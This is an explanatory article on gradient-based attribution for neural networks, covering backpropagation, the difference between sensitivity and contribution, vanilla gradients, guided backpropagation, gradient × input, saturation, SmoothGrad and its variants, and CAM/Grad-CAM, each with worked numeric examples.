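# Gradient saliency and integrated gradients for deep networks, from textbook heatmaps to circuit discovery

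## What does it mean to attribute a network's output?

Attribution methods score each part of a neural network's input, or each part of the network itself, by how much it mattered to one chosen output. When an image classifier labels a photograph "boat", an attribution method scores every pixel, and a heatmap of those scores is called a saliency map. When a language model continues a sentence with "Paris", an attribution method can score every word of the prompt or every internal part of the model. The methods that textbooks teach first compute these scores from derivatives, which are also used to train networks.

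Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, a chapter of course notes from Northeastern University, gives two reasons why deep networks need this extra analysis: the computation is too long to follow step by step, and a single input such as a pixel means very little on its own. Different communities have worked on the problem separately. Researchers in explainable AI score the inputs, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer what happens inside a network, score its internal parts. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these groups, along with a third that scores training examples, use much the same techniques under different names. The methods for inputs and internal parts share one formula, and most of the background below is needed to read it.

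### The network as a graph

A neural network performs many simple arithmetic operations in a fixed order. A computational graph represents them with nodes for the variables and operations, and edges that show where each result goes next. Quinton and Chin's lecture slides, *backward propagation revisted for deep neural networks*, use the example f = x·y − z. With x = 3, y = 2 and z = 1, the forward pass computes the product p = x·y = 6 and then f = p − z = 5.

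Backpropagation goes through the same graph from the output back to the inputs, starting with ∂f/∂f = 1. Since f = p − z, ∂f/∂p = 1 and ∂f/∂z = −1. Since p = xy, the chain rule gives ∂f/∂x = ∂f/∂p × y = 1 × 2 = 2 and ∂f/∂y = ∂f/∂p × x = 1 × 3 = 3. As a check, raising x from 3 to 3.01 raises f from 5 to 5.02, a change of 2 × 0.01.

In a real network most values feed into many later nodes, and the chain rule then adds up what comes back from each of them. Course notes from the University of Washington give the rule for a value v, where the sum runs over every node c that v feeds directly:

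∂f/∂v = Σ (∂f/∂c) · (∂c/∂v)

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that applying the chain rule all the way back turns the derivative of the output with respect to v into a sum over every path from v to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights and activation slopes along it.

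The backward pass has to start from a single number, but it then gives the derivative of that number with respect to every other variable in the graph, including internal values such as p in the toy example. The University of Edinburgh's *Backpropagation of Derivatives* defines the procedure by this property. According to lecture notes from Princeton University, computing all these derivatives takes a constant factor times the work of computing the function once. The obvious alternative is to cover part of the input and run the network again, which has to be repeated for each part. Bau counts hundreds of runs per image for sliding a grey square across a photograph, and deleting single pixels from a 224 × 224 image would take 50,176 runs.

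For an image classifier, the graph starts with pixel values, passes through intermediate values called activations, and ends in one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Attribution usually starts its backward pass from the score, since the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the scores of all the other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) encountered this problem in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, an early source of gradient heatmaps, when they searched for images that maximise a class.

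### ReLUs, feature maps and transformers

Such a graph mostly computes weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function in image networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 above zero and 0 below, so in the backward pass a ReLU either lets a derivative through or blocks it. Molnar's *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of his online textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives an example in which four units have inputs 1, 0, −1 and −10 and receive derivatives 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 from the layer above. The ReLUs pass back 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The largest derivative, 1.1, is blocked because its unit's input is zero. Such blocking is one way an input that helped produce the output can end up with a gradient near zero, a problem called saturation.

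A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A different pattern of on and off units gives a different weighted sum.

Simonyan and colleagues studied convolutional image classifiers. A convolutional layer slides a small filter (a grid of weights) over the image and computes one weighted sum at each location. These sums form a feature map, whose values are large wherever the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs in the image. Their network has 64 filters in its first layer, which produce 64 feature maps, and 256 filters in later layers, which take the earlier maps as input. Pooling layers between them shrink the maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. During backpropagation, the derivative then goes only to the location that held that value.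 The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one score for each class.

Language models have a different graph, the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description for interpretability work. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The embedding starts a running total at that token's position, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers consist of several attention heads in parallel, each of which moves information from one position to another. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, small networks of the ordinary kind) work on one position at a time. At the end, the unembedding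 matrix converts the final stream vector into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term per head and one per MLP layer, if one sets aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024, *Formulation*).

That makes heads and MLP layers, usually called components, natural things to score. The sum counts only what a head adds directly to the logit, though. A head in layer 3 also changes the input of every later head, and the derivative from a backward pass includes these indirect effects because it sums over all paths.

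### Sensitivity and contribution

The backward pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to every quantity in the network. How useful that derivative is depends on whether the question is about sensitivity or contribution. Sensitivity is whether a small change in an input would change the output. Contribution is how much of the output is due to that input, compared with a baseline in which the input was absent or different.

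For the one-input model f(x) = wx, the sensitivity is w for every x. The contribution is w(x − x′), where x′ is the baseline, so it is zero when x = x′, however large w is.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that predicts capital after ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. For $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, the model predicts $115,000. The last column below is an addition to their example and takes as its baseline a person who made the same first investment but not the second.

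| | Amount | Sensitivity | Contribution, baseline of nothing invested | Contribution, baseline of $100,000 and $0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First investment | $100,000 | 1.05 | $105,000 | $0 |
| Second investment | $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The sensitivities show where an extra dollar would earn the most, and they favour the second investment by almost ten to one. Most of the $115,000 came from the first investment, but the second entirely explains why this investor ended up richer than the neighbour. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, which must be a slip, since the total requires $10,000.) A contribution is always measured against a baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the ranking even in a model this simple.

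Sensitivity and attribution are easier to confuse for images, because both kinds of score are shown as heatmaps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) discusses a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels could uncover more of the rooster and raise the score, but the flowers are not evidence for a rooster. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) draws the same contrast with two questions about a car detector: "what makes this image more/less a car?" and "what makes this image a car?"

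Sensitivity is useful to measure. For example, the derivative is exactly the right tool for finding adversarial perturbations, which Ancona and colleagues mention and which are tiny changes to an image that flip the classifier's answer. But readers can mistake sensitivity scores for contribution scores, and the field's vocabulary does little to prevent this. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, calls the weights of a linear model the "contributions" of the input features, although the investment example shows that they are not. "Saliency" has three different meanings in the papers cited here. Simonyan and colleagues use it for the size of the derivative, and Montavon and colleagues use it for the input value alone. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which deals with text, uses it for the derivative times the input, in deliberate contrast to sensitivity. Ancona and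 colleagues prefer "local" for sensitivity and "global" for contribution, but their "global" still refers to a single input and its baseline, not to the model's behaviour in general.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no map with one score per input can answer both questions. Even a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, the D weights and a constant, so D scores cannot represent them all. A local score should also stay the same throughout one linear patch of a ReLU network, where the weights do not change, while the output changes from point to point. One therefore has to choose between the two questions before choosing a method.

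### One formula for pixels and components

Networks are not linear, and the usual way to carry w(x − x′) over to them is the first-order Taylor approximation. Near a point x, a smooth function looks like a straight line with slope f′(x), so

f(x) − f(x′) ≈ f′(x) · (x − x′)

In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight w times its change from the baseline. For a deep network, the derivative at the input can replace w, but the accuracy of the result depends on how far the input is from the baseline. For example, f(x) = x² has a slope of 6 at x = 3. With a baseline of 2.9, the formula gives 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, and the true difference is 0.59. With a baseline of 0, it gives 6 × 3 = 18, and the true difference is 9.

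With many inputs, the right-hand side becomes a sum of terms (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and each term is the score of one input. If the baseline is zero, the score is gradient × input. Simonyan and colleagues started from the same expansion in 2013 but kept only the size of the derivative, so their maps show sensitivity.

The gradient × input terms add up exactly to the difference in output when f is linear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restricts this property, called completeness, to linear functions, which is slightly too strict because Montavon and colleagues had already shown that it also holds for ReLU networks without bias terms. Completeness alone still leaves the individual attributions largely undetermined. For example, f = x₁·x₂ equals 6 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. Gradient × input gives each factor 6, for a total of 12, and setting either factor to zero removes the whole 6.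 Any split of the 6 between them satisfies completeness, so the choice of split is to some degree a convention. More generally, Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compared, including gradient × input and plain deletion of inputs, account for the removal of every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly, since one number per input cannot express how inputs interact. Once the baseline is chosen, the contributions in a linear model are fixed, whereas those in a deep network also depend on the method.

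The x in the Taylor formula can be a network's input or any intermediate activation. If we cut the computational graph at any depth, everything after the cut is a function of the values at the cut, and the backward pass already computes the derivatives with respect to those values. Simonyan and colleagues remarked in 2013 that gradient techniques apply to the activations of any layer. For example, x can be the brightness of a pixel and x′ the same pixel in a black image. It can also be a token's embedding, in which case x − x′ is a vector and the token's score is the sum of the products over its coordinates. Or x can be the output of an attention head on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", with x′ the output of the same head on a prompt about the Colosseum, and f the logit for "Paris". The formula then estimates how much that logit would drop if we replaced the first activation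 with the second. Actually making that replacement is called activation patching.

In their catalogue of methods, Zhang and colleagues classify both gradient × input and the gradient estimates of patching as first-order gradients. This is mathematically correct, but it does not mean that experience with one carries over to the other. The moves from a photograph to a black image and from one city's landmark to another's cover different distances in different spaces, and the example of x² shows how much an estimate can depend on the distance. Zhang and colleagues also report the opposing view, that each community developed its habits around its own problems and that the fields may do better if they stay separate.

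## What does the gradient of a prediction show, and what does SmoothGrad add?

Simonyan and colleagues turned the derivative of a class score into a picture in 2013. Textbooks now call their method the vanilla gradient, and most later gradient methods change one of its steps:

1. Run the image forward through the network and choose a class c, normally the one with the highest score S_c.
2. Run the backward pass from S_c to the pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and each of these values gets its own derivative.
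3. Drop the signs by taking absolute values.
4. Give each pixel the largest of its three absolute derivatives, and draw the results as a heatmap.

For the pixel in row i and column j, with k running over the three colours, the score is

M(i, j) = max over k of |∂S_c / ∂I(i, j, k)|

A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 colour values. One backward pass gives a derivative for each, and the saliency map reduces these to one number per pixel, or 50,176 in total.

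The last two steps are conventions that affect the picture. Suppose one pixel has derivatives 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and its neighbour has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Taking the maximum absolute value gives 0.5 for the first pixel and 0.3 for the neighbour. The code in Sankaran's 2026 course notes, also called *Saliency Maps*, averages the three absolute values instead, which gives 0.27 and 0.3, so the neighbour scores higher.

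*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives a practical reason for dropping the sign of the derivatives. A dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, although both are equally good evidence for "ball". Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps of photographs from absolute values, but the sign carries information for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also cap the largest values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have such large derivatives that the rest of the map would otherwise look black.

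Simonyan and colleagues expected the score to be most sensitive to pixels on the object. They tested this in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, where a system has to draw a box around the object. They took the brightest 5% of the map as object and the dimmest 30% as background, and let a colour segmentation algorithm fill in the rest. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, which is good for a network trained only on image labels. The winner, which had learned from labelled object locations, had an error of 29.9%. The result supports the claim that bright pixels tend to fall on or near the object, but the segmentation step also contributed to it. They added that step because a saliency map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object.

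### Three rules at a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted instead to see which pattern in an image had activated a particular feature map. Their DeconvNet keeps one activation, sets the others in its layer to zero and runs the network in reverse. It undoes max-pooling by putting each value back where the maximum was, applies a ReLU to the signal being passed back, and then applies the layer's filters in transposed form. The ReLU is there because feature maps are never negative, so their reconstructions should not be either.

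Simonyan and colleagues compared this procedure with backpropagation layer by layer. The two match at convolutions, where both apply the transposed filters, and at pooling layers, where both put values back at the maximum. They differ only at the ReLU. Let z be the ReLU's input in the forward pass and R the signal that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass. The vanilla gradient lets R through if z is positive, DeconvNet lets R through if R is positive, and guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, lets R through only if both are positive.

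A 2 × 2 patch with one unit for each combination of signs shows the difference:

| Unit | z (forward) | R (backward) | Vanilla gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | −4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because their network had no max-pooling layers, and without recorded maxima DeconvNet produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. Their rule blocks negative signals because these come from neurons that lower the activation of the unit under study, and it produced much sharper pictures. They call the result an "imputed" gradient, since neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes the true derivative of anything in the network.

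Blocking negative signals partway through the network can also remove positive evidence. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a tiny network that computes h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and then y = 1 − h. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.2, h is 0.6 and y is 0.4, and raising either input raises y at a rate of 1. The backward pass reaches the ReLU with a signal of −1, because y falls when h rises. The vanilla gradient passes this signal through the ReLU, and the weight of −1 on each input turns it into +1. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet set the signal to zero at the ReLU, so both inputs score 0 although they produced the whole output.

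Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the four methods they compared, but it often failed on images with a uniform background and was the worst at telling apart two objects in one picture. According to Sankaran's notes, its maps stay nearly the same when random numbers replace the trained weights.

### Gradient × input

Gradient × input, the Taylor estimate of contribution from a baseline of zero, keeps the sign of the derivative. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), it was meant to make maps sharper. Smilkov and colleagues write that the products look simpler and sharper, but they suspect that some of the sharpness comes from the image itself. A black-and-white edge in the image produces an edge in the product even where the gradient map is smooth.

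Because the baseline is zero, any input value of zero gets a score of zero. If black is encoded as 0, the map can't mark a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

In practice, zero often represents a colour other than black. The preprocessing in Sankaran's code, which is standard for ImageNet networks, subtracts a mean of 0.485 from the red channel and divides by 0.229. In that channel, black becomes −2.12 and white becomes 2.25, so a medium grey is the colour that always scores zero. The same photograph and the same network behaviour can therefore give different gradient × input maps depending on how engineers scaled the pixels.

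### Saturation

Multiplying by the input does not help where the derivative is zero. The toy network of Shrikumar and colleagues shows this when its inputs grow. Written in one line, it is

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then it stays at 1.

| x₁, x₂ | y | Gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
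| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At (1, 1) the ReLU receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so it outputs 0 and passes no gradient back. Both inputs helped bring the function's output to its maximum, but every gradient method described so far gives them a score of zero.

The gradient correctly measures sensitivity here, because no small change to either input would change y. But it fails to measure how much the inputs contributed relative to a baseline of (0, 0), where the output was 0. Deleting one input at a time also fails, since y is still 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Either input is enough on its own, so only removing both changes y. Similarly, a dog's face and its body may each be enough for a network to predict "dog". Integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a path from the baseline to the input, is the best-known answer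 to this problem.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe a related fault at the point where a ReLU switches on. For y = ReLU(x − 10), the output and the gradient × input score are both 0 at x = 9.99. At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01, but the score is 1 × 10.01 = 10.01, and the constant −10 accounts for the difference. Raising the input by 0.02 therefore raises its score by about 10, while the output rises by only 0.01.

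Saturation can also happen at the softmax, if the backward pass starts from a probability instead of a class score. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the difference between the two scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Sankaran's notes give this as the reason a confident model has small gradients even on important pixels. But with two classes the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every pixel, so a heatmap rescaled to its own maximum looks the same with or without it. ReLUs that have switched off inside the network distort the heatmap more, because they remove some inputs from it and leave others.

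### Why raw maps look noisy

Vanilla gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background as well as the object. Bau takes such detail as a sign of overconfidence, because a dark pixel between two bright ones probably belongs to the same shape, and it is hard to believe that pixel has no importance.

Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. They took one image and moved it slowly towards a copy with added noise of standard deviation 0.01, too little for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for the pixel they tracked changed a great deal. Such fluctuations are likely in ReLU networks because the gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at its border, and training does not reward smooth derivatives. *Explanation of Dynamic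 Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which deals with weather forecasts, gives the same explanation under the name "shattered gradients".

A function of one variable shows how large the effect can be:

f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

This function never differs from the straight line x by more than 0.01. Its derivative is 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. A tiny ripple in the output produces the largest part of the gradient because differentiation multiplies a ripple's amplitude by its frequency.

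The network's architecture may also add noise. According to *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), FORGrad's designers trace this noise mainly to max-pooling and striding (moving a filter several pixels at a time). To remove it, FORGrad filters the finest patterns out of each gradient before drawing the map.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) suggests that the noise reflects how much the network relies on rapidly varying information. It argues that when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs, a network whose output varies quickly with its input has a gradient that varies quickly from pixel to pixel. If this is right, a cleaner map leaves out real information about the network. Smilkov and colleagues allowed for this possibility in 2017, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still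 treats the question as open.

A heatmap meant to measure sensitivity should pick up the ripples that cause the speckle, but one meant to measure contribution should mostly ignore them, because a ripple of 0.01 adds almost nothing to the output, however steep it is.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy is to average. Make n copies of the image, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, compute the gradient for every copy and take the mean:

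SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇S_c(x + εᵢ), with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

They recommend a σ of 10 to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel value, which is 25 to 51 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies, so the method takes about 50 times as much computation as a vanilla map. It can be combined with any other gradient method. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still uses similar settings, with noise of 5 to 20% and about 50 samples.

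The average has an exact meaning. As n grows, it approaches the expected gradient over the noise, and for a continuous network the order of averaging and differentiating does not matter:

E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)]

The function on the right, E[f(x + ε)], is the network's average output over noisy copies of x. This average is the network's function after a Gaussian blur, and SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the blurred function.

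Consider a single ReLU at x = −0.5, where the unit is off and its plain gradient is 0. If SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1, a noisy copy lands above zero with probability 0.31. The gradient is 1 for those copies and 0 for the others, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.31. With 50 copies, the estimate is typically off by about 0.07. Averaging the unit's output over the same noise gives a smooth curve, which equals 0.20 at this point, where the real unit outputs 0.

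For the rippled function above, noise of σ = 0.01 averages the ripple away almost completely, and SmoothGrad returns the slope of the straight line, 1. With σ = 0.001, the ripple keeps about 61% of its strength, and the result still varies between about −5 and 7. SmoothGrad behaves as Smilkov and colleagues hoped when σ is large compared with the ripples and small compared with the structure that matters.

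The SmoothGrad paper reports a visual comparison on a random sample of 200 images, in which SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than those of vanilla gradients and integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. The paper acknowledges that no ground truth exists for such a comparison. In an example from Molnar's *Saliency Maps*, a network classifies an octopus as an eel with a probability of 70%. The vanilla map is blurry, while the SmoothGrad map mostly marks the octopus. This shows where the octopus is but doesn't explain why the network predicted an eel.

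### What smoothing cannot do

SmoothGrad explains the blurred network, while the original network makes the predictions. How far the two differ depends on σ, and the method offers no way to choose σ except by looking at the maps. Even for the single ReLU at x = −0.5, the answer changes completely:

| σ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad at x = −0.5 | below 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

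None of these values is more correct than the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes σ as a trade-off between locality and stability. Smilkov and colleagues add that the best noise level varies by image.

SmoothGrad also doesn't fix saturation at the recommended settings. In the two-input network at (1, 1), a noisy copy of the input has a non-zero gradient only if the noise brings the sum of the inputs below 1. The inputs range from 0 to 1, so 20% noise means σ = 0.2, and the smoothed gradient of each input is only about 0.0002. With σ = 1 it rises to 0.24, but that much noise would obscure most of a photograph.

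The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range for an image. A dark pixel of brightness 0.1 under noise of standard deviation 0.2 falls below zero in 31% of the copies. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), such samples add "inherent noise" of up to 12.62% to nearly every SmoothGrad map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises keeping each noisy image within the valid range. That is sensible, but SmoothGrad then no longer corresponds exactly to a Gaussian blur, because the noise near black or white is no longer Gaussian.

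The relation to the blurred network holds only for signed gradients. If the software takes the absolute value of each noisy copy's gradient before averaging, positive and negative fluctuations no longer cancel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. For example, gradients of 11 and −9 from two noisy copies average to 1, but their absolute values average to 10.

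### Squares and variances

Two variants replace the average of the gradients with another statistic. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies. A function with a steady input and a rippled one shows how much this changes:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 · sin(1000x₂), with σ = 0.01

| Statistic over the noisy copies | x₁ | x₂ |
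|---|---|---|
| Average gradient (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 1 |
| Square of the average gradient | 9 | 1 |
| Average of the squared gradients (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 9 | 51 |
| Variance of the gradients (VarGrad) | 0 | 50 |

SmoothGrad ranks x₁ first, and x₁'s slope is in fact three times as steep. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rank x₂ first because of a ripple that moves the output by at most 0.01. VarGrad gives x₁ a score of zero because a constant gradient has no variance. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) cites a theoretical result that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. For f(x) = x², for example, the variance is 4σ² at every x, whether the slope there is 0 or 100.

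The table includes the square of the average because papers use the name SmoothGrad-Squared for two different statistics. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines it as the square of the SmoothGrad map, which leaves the ranking by absolute value unchanged. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) squares the gradients before averaging them. Readers comparing published results have to check which formula each paper used.

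The two variants have done surprisingly well in tests, given the toy example. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) ranks methods by deleting the pixels they score highest and retraining the classifier. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than a single gradient and sometimes did worse, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad far outperformed the rest. The two also behaved almost identically. The average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average (in the table, 51 = 50 + 1), and for many images the square of the average was very small.

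The most likely explanation is that gradients fluctuate most where the image contains something the network responds to, so their variance marks whole objects. Consistent with this, the benchmark reports that both variants seem to remove whole objects. If so, they are good at finding the region that matters but don't show whether a pixel there raises or lowers the score.

The noise level σ matters for these variants too. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) treats differentiating and adding noise together as a band-pass filter. Differentiation strengthens fast variations in the network's output, the noise suppresses the fastest ones, and σ determines which band remains. Two analysts who use different noise levels can therefore get different SmoothGrad-Squared maps for the same prediction. NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights instead of its inputs,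 and FusionGrad adds it to both. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups these two methods with SmoothGrad as ways of "adding noise to reduce noise".

### SmoothGrad as a local linear fit

The blurred network has a second description that needs no derivatives. LIME, a popular method from outside the gradient family, changes an input at random many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. The weights of the simple model are the explanation. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a version they call C-LIME, which uses Gaussian noise and an ordinary least-squares line. They prove that C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same scores as the number of samples grows, if both use the same noise. For independent noise of variance σ², the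 score of input i is

cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ², where a is the noisy copy of x

With Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad's average gradient for an input equals the slope of a regression of the output on that noisy input. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which states that the covariance between the noisy input and the output equals σ² times the average gradient. For the single ReLU at x = −0.5 with σ = 1, the covariance and the average gradient are both 0.31.

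The equivalence makes SmoothGrad easier to interpret, because its scores are the weights of the linear model that best fits the network's behaviour on noisy copies of the input. It does not extend to standard LIME, because that version discretises the features, weights samples by their distance from the input and favours explanations with few features.

SmoothGrad also needs far fewer samples than C-LIME when there are many inputs. Agarwal and colleagues derive a bound on the number of samples that grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than linearly for C-LIME. About 100 samples were enough for the two methods to agree in their experiments, but the experiments used small networks and tabular data with 2 to 15 features. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, an ordinary least-squares fit needs more samples than that to determine its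 weights, while SmoothGrad uses about 50 backward passes.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that SmoothGrad is robust, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. The explanation changes at a rate of at most G/(2σ), where G is the largest gradient of the network and σ is the noise level, so doubling the noise halves the bound. But a robust explanation is not necessarily accurate. With enough noise, the scores hardly depend on the input, so the explanation is very stable but of little use for understanding the particular prediction.

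Evaluations that reward stability will therefore tend to favour smoothing. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) tests how settings affect the scores of three leading methods on ImageNet. Most settings made no significant difference. The exception was a parameter that adds SmoothGrad-like noise to expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines. More noise made the maps significantly simpler and raised their robustness scores, as we would expect from the theorem even if the maps were no more accurate.

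## How does Grad-CAM turn gradients into a heatmap?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer and builds its heatmap from that layer's feature maps, whereas vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad continue to the pixels. The heatmap is coarse but depends strongly on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for both classes, while Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the cat class and the dog for the dog class.

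### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), needs a network with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map into a single number, a step called global average pooling, and one linear layer turns these averages into class scores. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, saw that this ending ties each class score to locations in the image. Let A_k be the k-th feature map, Z the number of positions in it and w_k the weight that connects it to class c. Leaving out the constant, the score is

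S_c = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) · Σ_ij A_k(i, j) = (1/Z) · Σ_ij [ Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j) ]

The second form only swaps the order of the sums. The bracketed part gives one number per location, and these numbers make up the class activation map. Their average is exactly the class score, so the map shows each location's contribution to the score, relative to a baseline in which every activation is zero.

Many networks of the time did not end this way, so Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from AlexNet and VGGnet, added a new convolutional layer, pooling and a linear classifier, and trained the networks further on 1.3 million images. Top-1 classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9%. The modified networks could locate objects without being trained on object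 locations. The best, a modified GoogLeNet, had a top-5 localization error of 37.1% on the ImageNet test set, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on locations.

### Replacing the weights with gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, get the weights from a backward pass instead, so the network needs no changes:

1. Run the image forward, choose a class c and choose a convolutional layer, normally the last one.
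2. Run the backward pass from S_c to that layer. Every position in every feature map gets a derivative.
3. Average the derivatives over each feature map to get one weight per map, α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂S_c / ∂A_k(i, j).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.
6. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

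In one line, the map before enlargement is

L_c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k )

In a network that ends in global average pooling, the score depends on A_k(i, j) only through the average of A_k, so the derivative of the score with respect to A_k(i, j) is w_k / Z at every position. Averaging these identical derivatives gives α_k = w_k / Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the class activation map divided by Z, a constant that rescaling removes.

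A small example has two 2 × 2 feature maps, A1 = [[1, 0], [0, 2]] with weight 0.5 and A2 = [[0, 4], [0, 0]] with weight −0.25. The weighted sum is

0.5 · A1 − 0.25 · A2 = [[0.5, −1], [0, 1]]

and the ReLU turns it into [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]. The heatmap is brightest at the bottom right. If the network ended in global average pooling over these four positions, its class weights would be 2 and −1, and CAM would give [[2, −4], [0, 4]], which is four times the sum above.

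The ReLU has discarded the −1 at the top right, where the evidence against the class was as strong as the evidence for it at the bottom right. In the finished heatmap, the top right looks the same as the bottom left, where there was no evidence either way. The values summed to the pooled network's score of 0.5 before the ReLU, but they sum to 1.5 after it.

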